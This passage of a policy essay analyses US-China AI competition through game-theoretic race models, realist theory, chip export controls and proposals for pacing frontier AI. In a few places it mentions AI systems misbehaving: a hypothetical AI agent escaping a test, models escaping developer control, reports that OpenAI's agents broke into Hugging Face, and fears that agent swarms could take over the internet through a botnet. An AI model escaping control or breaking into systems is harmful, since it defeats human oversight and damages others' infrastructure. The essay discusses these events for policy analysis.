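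Taken literally, this result would make the published measurements of the American lead a hazard. But the paper assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption for a race between two states. The probability of winning depends on the difference in performance and on the race's "decisiveness", *m*. A lead of *d* wins with probability

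1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*)).

With a lead of 0.1, that is about 55% when *m* is 2 and over 99% when *m* is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves the odds. Public knowledge of both sides' abilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in ability, and this outweighs the danger when they learn they are close.

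The paper's historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The example is good evidence that exaggerated fears can speed up a race, though Khrushchev was spreading misinformation as well as keeping secrets.

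Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which both states, not just the winner, affect the danger. The more the eventual loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because a state that takes precautions slows only itself but makes both states safer. This resembles the free-riding problem above. It also fits AI better than assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a laboratory in second place can also lose control of a model.

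A long lead may restrain both sides. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a country that is behind will not use a risky technology before it catches up, provided that the two countries are only moderately hostile or that it isn't very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors, a larger gap lowers risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. An American who wants a long lead for safety therefore also needs to judge how hostile China is.

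*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about superintelligence, contains the published model closest to the four cases. Two states either race, with a 15% chance that the winner causes a catastrophe, or pause and develop safely. The benefit of winning safely is 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale. The model produces four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does, and in Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to. In Preemption, both race, and in Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races.

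Under these formulas, a state needs a much higher *C* to justify pausing alone than to justify pausing with its rival. Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty. Each is willing to pause alongside the other if it puts *C* above about 1.6, but it will pause while the other races only if it puts *C* above about 8.9. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

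A lead changes this for both states. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both follow the same policy, it will pause alone once *C* exceeds roughly 1.4. The follower will race against a pausing leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower races, even though both judge the catastrophe equally bad. On these assumptions too, a country with a long lead has less reason to wait for its rival.

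But when both states pause in the model, one of them still wins the race and collects the prize safely, unlike in an ordinary moratorium. The results are therefore better evidence for strict safety rules than for the ban on superintelligence that Sanders wants. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. The 15% figure is the authors' reading of expert surveys that they admit are very uncertain.

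Researchers disagree on which game advanced AI resembles. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in such games, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman, cited by Roussel and colleagues, consider the race to superintelligence a problem of trust, since both states would lose from racing. This matters because talks can solve a problem of trust, but a prisoner's dilemma needs penalties.

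### Abiri's case against the "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, challenges the competitiveness argument on the same national security grounds its supporters use. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. He summarizes this belief as "win first, tidy up later" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first brings more security than hasty development destroys.

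He cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. On a popular ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 but only 1.7% ahead in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had far more computing power and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment. Methods spread through published research, open models, stolen data and employees who change jobs. A country that gives up safety for speed therefore accepts a lasting risk for an advantage that may disappear within months.

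He doubts that rules slow developers much. In Britain, companies that tested financial products under a regulator's supervision got approval 40% faster than under the usual process. In America, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing estimates that a 2010 American banking law cost banks more than $50 billion a year.

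His security argument covers three periods. In the near term, deregulation removes the labels, disclosure duties and legal liability that make fake videos and automated fraud harder to spread. Within a few years, models may help more people make biological weapons, and unregulated developers would have less reason to check for this. Later, a race could push a country into deploying a system it can't control. He also answers the claim that democracies must build such a system first so that it has good values. If nobody has secured it, he says, an authoritarian state can steal it and change the values.

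In the payoff model's terms, Abiri argues that *c* and *g* are small and *b* is large. In his view, losing or gaining a lead that vanishes in months matters little, and well-designed rules cause little delay and prevent serious dangers. If he is right on all three, the United States is in the regulate-anyway case and should act without waiting for Beijing.

The evidence supports some parts of Abiri's argument better than others. His British and American examples mostly compare a good approval process with a slower one. They show that regulators can work faster, but not that companies with an approval process are as fast as companies without one. The shrinking gap between American and Chinese models makes a lead less valuable, but it also makes overtaking easier, and the race models predict the most dangerous corner-cutting between close rivals. Abiri allows that the sacrifice might be rational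 if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. Chatbot rankings can't show whether the first superintelligent system would bring such benefits, because no such system has existed.

His title is also in tension with his argument. "Mutually assured deregulation" suggests a trap in which each country drops its rules because the other does. He finds a narrower version of this logic in Beijing, which softened its 2023 draft rules for generative AI while keeping its controls on content. But if a country benefits from regulating whatever its rival does, there is no trap. Two countries that refuse to regulate have misjudged their own interests, and either can correct its mistake alone.

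His explanation for the mistake fits this second reading. He says that companies that dislike rules exaggerate the race, and that people tend to assume one side's gain is the other's loss even where both could benefit. In effect, governments behave as if *c* were 5 when it is 1. Better evidence would then help more than a treaty. For superintelligence, though, he says that only coordinated governance would let countries verify each other's safety measures. That sounds like a problem of assurance or temptation, so his case for acting alone is stronger for the near-term dangers than for superintelligence.

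### What a two-country model leaves out

Companies build AI systems, and most of an American company's strongest competitors are also American. More competitors usually means more danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with an enmity of 1 and abilities from 0 to 2 that nobody knows, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from zero to 60%. But Congress can stop a race among American companies by binding all of them at once, so that none loses customers to a careless domestic competitor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond a state's borders. American rules can therefore remove part of the pressure to cut corners even if China does nothing.

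Companies may also have their own reasons to be careful. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), firms advance 1.5 steps a round if they develop unsafely and 1 step if they develop safely, over an expected nine rounds. Each unsafe round raises a firm's own risk of losing everything at the end. An accident in the game ruins only the firm that took the risk, which gives it a reason to slow down. Firms have less reason to slow down when a catastrophe would fall on everyone, so the case for regulation is strongest for those risks.

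Nobody in Congress knows the true values of *b*, *c* and *g* either. Suppose *b* is 3, *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 7, and China never regulates. The average cost is 4, so a permanent rule would lose an average of 1 a year. But suppose Congress can observe the cost after one year and repeal the rule if it is high. If the cost is 7, the country loses 4 once, and if it is 1, the country gains 2 every year, or 10 over five years. The average result over five years is a gain of 3. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to prefer rules that Congress can reverse, unless one year of high costs would permanently lose the country its lead.

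Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. In the temptation case, suppose each country regulates until the other cheats and then never regulates again. Cheating brings 7 once and nothing afterwards, while keeping the bargain brings 6 in every round. If δ is the probability of another round, keeping the bargain brings an expected total of 6 / (1 − δ), which is at least 7 when δ is at least 1/7, or about 14%. The threat of retaliation can then replace a formal penalty.

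*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) concludes that mutual restraint holds only if each country can retaliate in time when the other secretly advances, and that rivals of similar ability have less time to do so. It also finds that a leader that slows down alone can lose its lead if it advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research.

Repeated play also changes the value of information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared danger. Low risk sustains a permanent race, while high risk rules one out. Hidden abilities make restraint harder to maintain in this model, whereas ignorance of abilities is safest in the single race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues. Countries that hope to restrain each other for years therefore need to know about each other's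 progress.

Disagreement about *b* is the hardest thing to model. Suppose *c* and *g* are both 2. An official who puts *b* at 1 sees a prisoner's dilemma, while a senator who puts it at 3 thinks the United States should regulate whatever China does. They can reach these opposite conclusions even if they agree about China and the cost of the rule. Sanders, who fears the destruction of humanity, puts *b* very high.

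The two governments can disagree in the same way. If Washington puts *b* at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1, the United States gains 1 by regulating alone, and China won't follow. If Chinese officials adopted the American estimate, both countries would regulate and the American payoff would rise to 6. Scientists from the two countries might change Beijing's estimate by sharing their evidence, without a treaty or penalties. But Beijing would have a reason to hide its change of mind if it thought Washington would offer something in return for a rule that China now wanted anyway.

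## What do realism and leverage say about cooperating with a rival?

In the payoff model, the United States cares only about its own results. Realist thinkers on international politics believe that governments also care about what their rivals gain and cooperate only when it serves their own interests. Bessent reasoned this way in May, when he said China was willing to talk because of the American lead.

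### Why realists expect some cooperation, but not much

Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states. A company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, but a country may have to fend for itself if another country cheats or attacks it. Governments therefore watch what their rivals can do, whatever those rivals say they intend.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure, even when all of them want only to be safe. If one country buys tanks to guard its border, its neighbor buys some too, and both end up poorer and more afraid. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defense. Neighbors fear a fortress less than a tank because a fortress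 can't cross the border.

Advanced AI looks more like the tank, because it can be used for attack or defense. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair them or help a criminal exploit them, and an observer can't tell from a satellite photograph of a data center which use its owner intends. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier than defending, since it helps defenders too.

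Joseph Grieco added in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if its rival would benefit more, because the rival could later use the difference against it. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is what the state gains, *W* is what its rival gains, and *k* is how much the state minds the gap. He expected *k* to be larger towards an old adversary than towards an ally, and larger in military matters than in economic ones.

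Suppose an American testing rule would give the United States a benefit of 2 and China a benefit of 4, even though China doesn't adopt it. The rule is worth 2 − 2*k* to Washington, which is the American benefit minus *k* times the gap between the two. If *k* is 0.5, the rule is still worth 1. If *k* is above 1, Washington would rather not have the rule, even though it makes Americans safer. In the payoff model, a *k* above 1 turns even the most favorable case into a prisoner's dilemma.

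Other scholars thought Grieco had exaggerated the importance of relative gains. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that they matter much less when many states are involved, but that helps little here because the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else in AI. Robert Powell's argument from the same year, that a rival's gain matters if the rival can use it against you, is more useful. China could use better chips to build better weapons, but it gains no power over America if an American rule stops chatbots from encouraging suicide. So *k* should be close to zero for many consumer rules and high for anything that slows the most capable models.

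John Mearsheimer, among the most pessimistic realists, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that international bodies mostly reflect the balance of power and have little independent influence on what states do. But even he accepted that rivals sometimes cooperate, if the deal roughly matches their relative power and addresses the fear of cheating. He gave Cold War arms control as an example. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers, and each could count the other's with its own satellites, so they didn't need to trust each other or an international agency.

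On this view, rivals can make a deal when both fear the same outcome, neither gains much more than the other, and each would notice cheating early enough to respond. The theory's weakness is that nobody can measure *k*. Someone who dislikes a deal can always say China would gain too much, and if both governments sign it anyway, a realist can say the gains must have been even. Realism is therefore better at ranking possible agreements than at predicting which ones governments will make.

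### Which AI agreements would help China more?

Trump made the relative-gains argument on 26 September, as Xi's visit to Washington ended. CBS News quotes him as saying, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," and "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

He has a point about technical secrets. If American and Chinese engineers explained to each other how they trained their best models, the Chinese would probably learn more than the Americans. But Trump's government had just agreed to set up an incident channel, a line for communicating about serious AI incidents, which doesn't require either side to explain how its models work.

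The safest agreements reveal nothing about either side's technology. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was even-handed but still took more than a year to negotiate, according to *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), an essay by Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time. Sullivan writes that Chinese officials were wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia, China's partner, had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

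If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had escaped from a test, Chinese officials would learn roughly what the agent could do, and perhaps which security flaw it had used. Washington could limit the damage by reporting when the agent escaped, what it had broken into and whether it was still running, without describing how it escaped. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

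Talks with China about testing AI models need clear limits. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants the American and Chinese governments to discuss how to organize red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. But he would not let them share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge they feed into models in fields such as biology. He also wants American developers to help prepare the talks, so that officials don't give away secrets by accident. These limits are sensible, though people won't always agree on where a testing method ends and instructions for an attack begin.

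Verification could reveal the most, because inspectors checking that a laboratory obeyed a limit on training might have to examine its chips, its records and perhaps the model itself. Sullivan points out that missiles and warheads have signatures that other countries can detect, whereas an algorithm's abilities are hard to discern. The same model can also speed up medical research and help design a weapon. So AI often fails to meet the realist condition that each side can detect cheating, and the inspections that would fix this may expose some of the leader's secrets.

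Grieco's formula shows how two wary governments might choose the less useful agreement. Suppose an incident channel gives each country a gain of 1, while a joint testing program gives the United States 3 and China 5. The channel is worth 1 to Washington whatever *k* is, because the gains are equal. The testing program is worth 3 − 2*k*, so Washington prefers the channel if *k* is above 1, even though the program's absolute gain for the United States is three times as large.

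Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. VOA reports that he attributes this to China being behind the United States in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore has secrets to protect, and China doesn't want to lock in second place. McGuire still thinks talks can build some confidence and help each government understand the risks.

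His estimate fits the record well, but it describes current fears, which could change. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and shut down a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would probably care more about preventing another accident and less about how much America gained from helping them.

### What the United States can offer or withhold

Export controls are different from leverage, although people often confuse the two. Withholding a chip from China regardless of what China does may slow Chinese developers, but it gives Beijing no reason to behave differently. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a threat must come with an assurance. Threatening to shoot an intruder will stop him only if he believes that stopping will keep him from being shot.

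The United States controls several things that China wants, each with drawbacks as a bargaining tool.

| What Washington can grant or withhold | Why China wants it | What weakens it as leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese chips are much less powerful | Beijing restricts imports, and smugglers get around the ban |
| Chipmaking tools | China could make better chips itself | Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the tools |
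| Computing power rented abroad | Chinese companies can use chips they can't buy | Data centers in many countries have to comply |
| Access to the leading models | Chinese developers can learn from them | Washington can't take back what they have learned |

The United States has a large lead over China in AI chips. In June Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complaining that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. It adds that Chinese chipmakers might be at or near parity if the first Trump administration had not blocked their access to advanced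 manufacturing equipment.

But the gap in chips has not produced an equally large gap in models. Chinese laboratories have worked hard to get more out of limited computing power, as Brookings describes, and by most measurements American models are only months ahead. Chips therefore give Washington less influence over what Chinese developers can do than one might infer from Feith's numbers.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is powerful but a generation behind the Blackwell chips that the United States still keeps from China. Under rules issued in January 2026, the Commerce Department reviews each license application separately. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and a third party must test the chips in the United States, according to Financial Express'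 *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A Taiwanese company makes the chips, and the U.S. government collects a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States.

By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them, without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

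Washington offered China H200 chips, but Beijing turned most of the shipment away. It wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, even though those companies need more computing power than domestic suppliers can easily provide. Offering H200s would therefore win few safety commitments from the Chinese government, even if Alibaba or Tencent might want the chips.

The Commerce Department's November rule covers data centers anywhere in the world that rent computing power to Chinese companies, or to customers outside China whose ultimate parent company is in China. The limit above which a data center's suppliers need a license equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is low, given that several Chinese companies had each legally bought about 10,000.

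Data centers can't avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work between linked sites. They may also need a license if they start serving such a customer after the chips arrive. Those already over the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a license, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will pass the chips on. American-owned buyers there can avoid this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

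In early December, leaders of both chambers agreed to attach three chip measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described an earlier text as a permanent ban. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking tools and then apply controls to foreign companies. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these tools, expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has much to lose by agreeing.

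China has leverage too. It mines and refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for missiles, drones and many electronic products. It restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, then relaxed the restrictions in return for lower American tariffs. American data centers also depend on Chinese components, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The United States therefore has to allow for Chinese retaliation, such as limits on rare-earth magnets, whenever it threatens to restrict chips.

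### Would Beijing believe Washington?

A threat is more credible if carrying it out would do little harm to the country making it. Nvidia loses sales when the United States keeps Blackwell chips from China, but a data center in Texas might buy them instead. Blacklisting a hundred Chinese companies could lead China to cut off America's supply of rare earths, and the administration held off on the blacklisting in June.

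Washington's recent deals have also made its offers harder to interpret. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Trump had asked for 20%, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026). In December he allowed sales of the more capable H200 for a 25% share. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes a wider change in export controls, from a narrow security tool to a general instrument of trade policy.

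A Chinese negotiator could conclude from this that chips are for sale and that Washington wants money. China would then have little reason to make a burdensome promise about AI safety in exchange for a chip that may be available next year for a fee. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that the United States got little for the December concession and that China didn't even want the chips. It is right that the United States got little for AI safety, since the 25% went to the US Treasury and no public condition required the buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

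Writing the controls into law would make threats more believable. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* observes that a president could then no longer trade them away. But he also couldn't promise to relax them unless the law gave him a waiver. A permanent ban on Blackwell sales would rule out the most valuable concession, whatever Beijing offered in return. An 18-month ban would do less harm to a future negotiation, because a president could offer not to renew it.

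The November rule has the opposite problem. It lets the Commerce Department approve or refuse each license, so an administration could in principle approve data centers that serve Chinese developers with good safety records. But the published conditions concern who the customer is and how much computing power it uses, not its safety record. Beijing might also expect the rule to fail in court, because a company that sues could quote the department's own earlier advice. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

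The officials responsible also disagree with each other. The Commerce Department's announcement, BIS (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and WilmerHale's lawyers read that credit as a sign of a split. Treasury Secretary Bessent has reportedly led criticism of how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick enforces the chip controls. A foreign government that knows about this disagreement may wait to see which side wins.

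A law can also tie exports directly to another country's AI rules, as in Belfield's proposal to let only countries with certified rules import advanced chips. The data center bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March appears to do something similar, by barring exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. Such a condition would be leverage in the full sense, because a country could regain access by changing its laws. The bill's export ban would also weaken the view that Sanders is naive about Beijing. But it would add little pressure on China, which already can't buy the best American chips, and American allies would have the most to lose.

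### Strength first, chips for safety, or separate talks

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the best-known advocate of negotiating from a long lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower development and proposed that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that they comply. He wanted Washington to stop selling China advanced chips, act against smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from training models on the answers of American ones without permission. He wrote that the democracies' lead should be "as large as possible". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that the United States should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

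Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that this would help them engage Chinese experts on safety. A lead that long would give American developers time to test a model without falling behind. It might also persuade Beijing that it can't win by racing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy, since Chinese companies sell cheaper competitors to its products, but that doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

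The main gap in the leverage argument is that nobody has said how large the United States' lead must be before it starts bargaining with it. If the goal is a lead "as large as possible", the United States would never trade any of it away. And if China expects to face the same controls whatever it agrees to, it has no reason to accept limits in exchange for relief.

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to use the threat of "throttling" China's progress to win a deal that binds both sides. Unlike Amodei's controls, this threat comes with a demand that Beijing can meet. But the deal would have to leave China a chance to catch up, and a president who doesn't want to "open it up" would find that hard to sign.

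Whether to wait also depends on whether the chip gap is widening or narrowing. If Feith is right that it will widen, America's bargaining position will improve by 2027. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that controls give Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. If he is right, each year of controls helps China stop needing American chips sooner, and Washington should bargain soon. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but Beijing's refusal to import most of the H200s suggests that Chinese officials also see a benefit in protecting Huawei.

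A second approach is to sell China the chips now, in return for stronger safety measures. Singer says Washington should reject any such "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He doesn't argue the point at length, but realist theory suggests several reasons. China could keep the chips after breaking its promise, and Washington might not notice the breach. More computing power would also help Chinese developers build more capable models, which would need better safety measures. And the United States could be trading chips for tests that Beijing would have required anyway, for its own protection.

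The idea looks somewhat better if Washington rents out computing power instead of selling chips. A data center can cut off a customer within hours, so the United States could end access as soon as it suspected cheating. Suppose it allowed a Chinese developer to rent 5,000 chips for a year, on the condition that independent experts test each new model before release. If the developer refused a test in June, it would lose access for the remaining months. But it would keep every model it had already trained, so renting reduces the risk without removing it. The two governments would also still need to find experts they both trust.

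Sullivan recommends continuing talks about AI risk while both countries compete hard for the lead. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, also wants to keep safety talks separate from the competition over technology. That separation would keep a dispute over chips from delaying a warning about an escaped AI agent. Neither side would have to make concessions to get the other's cooperation on safety, so the talks could continue while the terms on other issues change.

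The drawback of separate talks is that they can only produce what both governments already want. One side also can't easily keep the subjects apart if the other won't. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, according to Singer, while the Chinese sent diplomats who hoped to get export controls lifted.

Sullivan and Amodei are closer than a reader might expect from the labels. Sullivan worked to keep the American lead when he was in government, and Amodei welcomed the incident channel. They differ mainly in what they expect from talks. Sullivan thinks talks are urgent because the competition is so intense, while Amodei hopes that a longer lead will make a more ambitious agreement possible. Separate talks seem best suited to an incident channel, which requires neither side to give up much. Such talks are unlikely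 to produce a verified limit on training, because a country that gives up a chance to win would want something in return.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They reasoned that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. If the rival succeeded, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone might die. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

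The sabotage would start with spying and go on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run. If those failed, a state could bomb the data center. To keep the threats from causing a war, the paper recommends that states make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and that they build large data centers far from cities. It also recommends controls on chips and investment in domestic chip production.

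This appeals to realists because it needs neither trust nor a treaty. It also reverses Trump's reasoning, since a leader who refuses to open anything up makes a frightened rival more likely to attack, and a lead "as large as possible" could become a reason for sabotage.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization, warned that attacks on AI projects could escalate. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, but a country that threatens a rival's AI projects is threatening to strike first, to stop something the rival may describe as ordinary research. An American president who ordered strikes on a data center in Inner Mongolia would have to expect China to retaliate with missiles.

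Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected that states can't observe what they are supposed to deter. Satellites can detect a very large data center but not a better training method, such as those behind DeepSeek's efficient models. A state that relied on the size of data centers might miss the dangerous project and bomb a harmless one. This is an acute form of Jervis's problem, since a government would have to decide within weeks whether a rival's new data center was meant for commercial products or for world domination.

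The proposal also does nothing about lesser dangers, because nobody will bomb a data center to prevent the release of an open-weight model that helps criminals attack hospitals. Even for superintelligence, governments would have to tell each other what they consider intolerable, so deterrence would need some of the dialogue it seems to replace.

### Does pressure make safety look like containment?

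The main objection to negotiating from strength is that it may spoil the negotiation. If the Americans who ask China to slow down for safety also want to keep China behind, Chinese officials have reason to think safety is a pretext.

Some in Beijing think foreign rivals want to hold China back in AI. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a Cold War playbook "packed with containment provisions targeting China". A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. The same weekend, a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

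Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes an exchange in Beijing that suggests the suspicion isn't confined to newspapers. Its American writer reminded a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow took over ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. Americans often cite the arms treaties as proof that rivals can cooperate, but a Chinese listener may remember that the Soviet Union no longer exists.

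Other evidence suggests that Beijing can resent the controls and still talk. Biden and Xi agreed on nuclear weapons in 2024, while Washington's 2022 chip controls were in force. A more direct test came on 17 November 2026, when Beijing threatened countermeasures against the new rule on rented computing power. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account called for closer coordination on AI safety without mentioning chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

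Too many things changed in 2026 to isolate the effect of any one of them on cooperation. Trump relaxed the H200 controls in January, and the two governments were discussing AI guardrails by May, so a defender of gentler treatment could argue that the concession worked. It may have helped, but Beijing blocked most of those chips, so they can hardly have been why it agreed to talk. The truce over tariffs and rare earths is at least as good an explanation.

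The agreements that survived the pressure were also the ones that required the least. China could endorse human control of AI, or agree to an incident channel, without slowing any of its developers. Chinese suspicion that America wants to keep China behind would matter far more if Washington asked Beijing to limit training or admit inspectors, because officials who held that suspicion would see the request as proof. American negotiators would have a better answer for them if American laboratories were already obeying the same limit.

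## Can the United States slow frontier AI development without China?

Testing a model before release may cost its developer a few weeks of sales, but the developer's researchers can keep working. A rule that slows the research itself directly reduces the United States' lead, because Chinese laboratories get closer every month that American ones make no progress. The argument that the United States needs China's cooperation is therefore stronger for a slowdown than for other AI rules.

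Calls for a slowdown date back at least to a 2023 open letter that urged a pause. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because studying such weak models would have taught people little about controlling advanced AI. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaves just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

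### Three proposals for a slower pace

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. They reasoned that no company or country can slow progress alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

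The United States could pay for much of this research alone, such as work on checking what a data center is computing. But Chinese officials would hardly trust a monitoring device that Americans had designed in secret, which is a good reason to involve other countries early.

Amodei's September essay goes further. By "pacing" he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, while outsiders confirm that they have done so. He proposes three steps:

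1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outside experts roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need help from their governments, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
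3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

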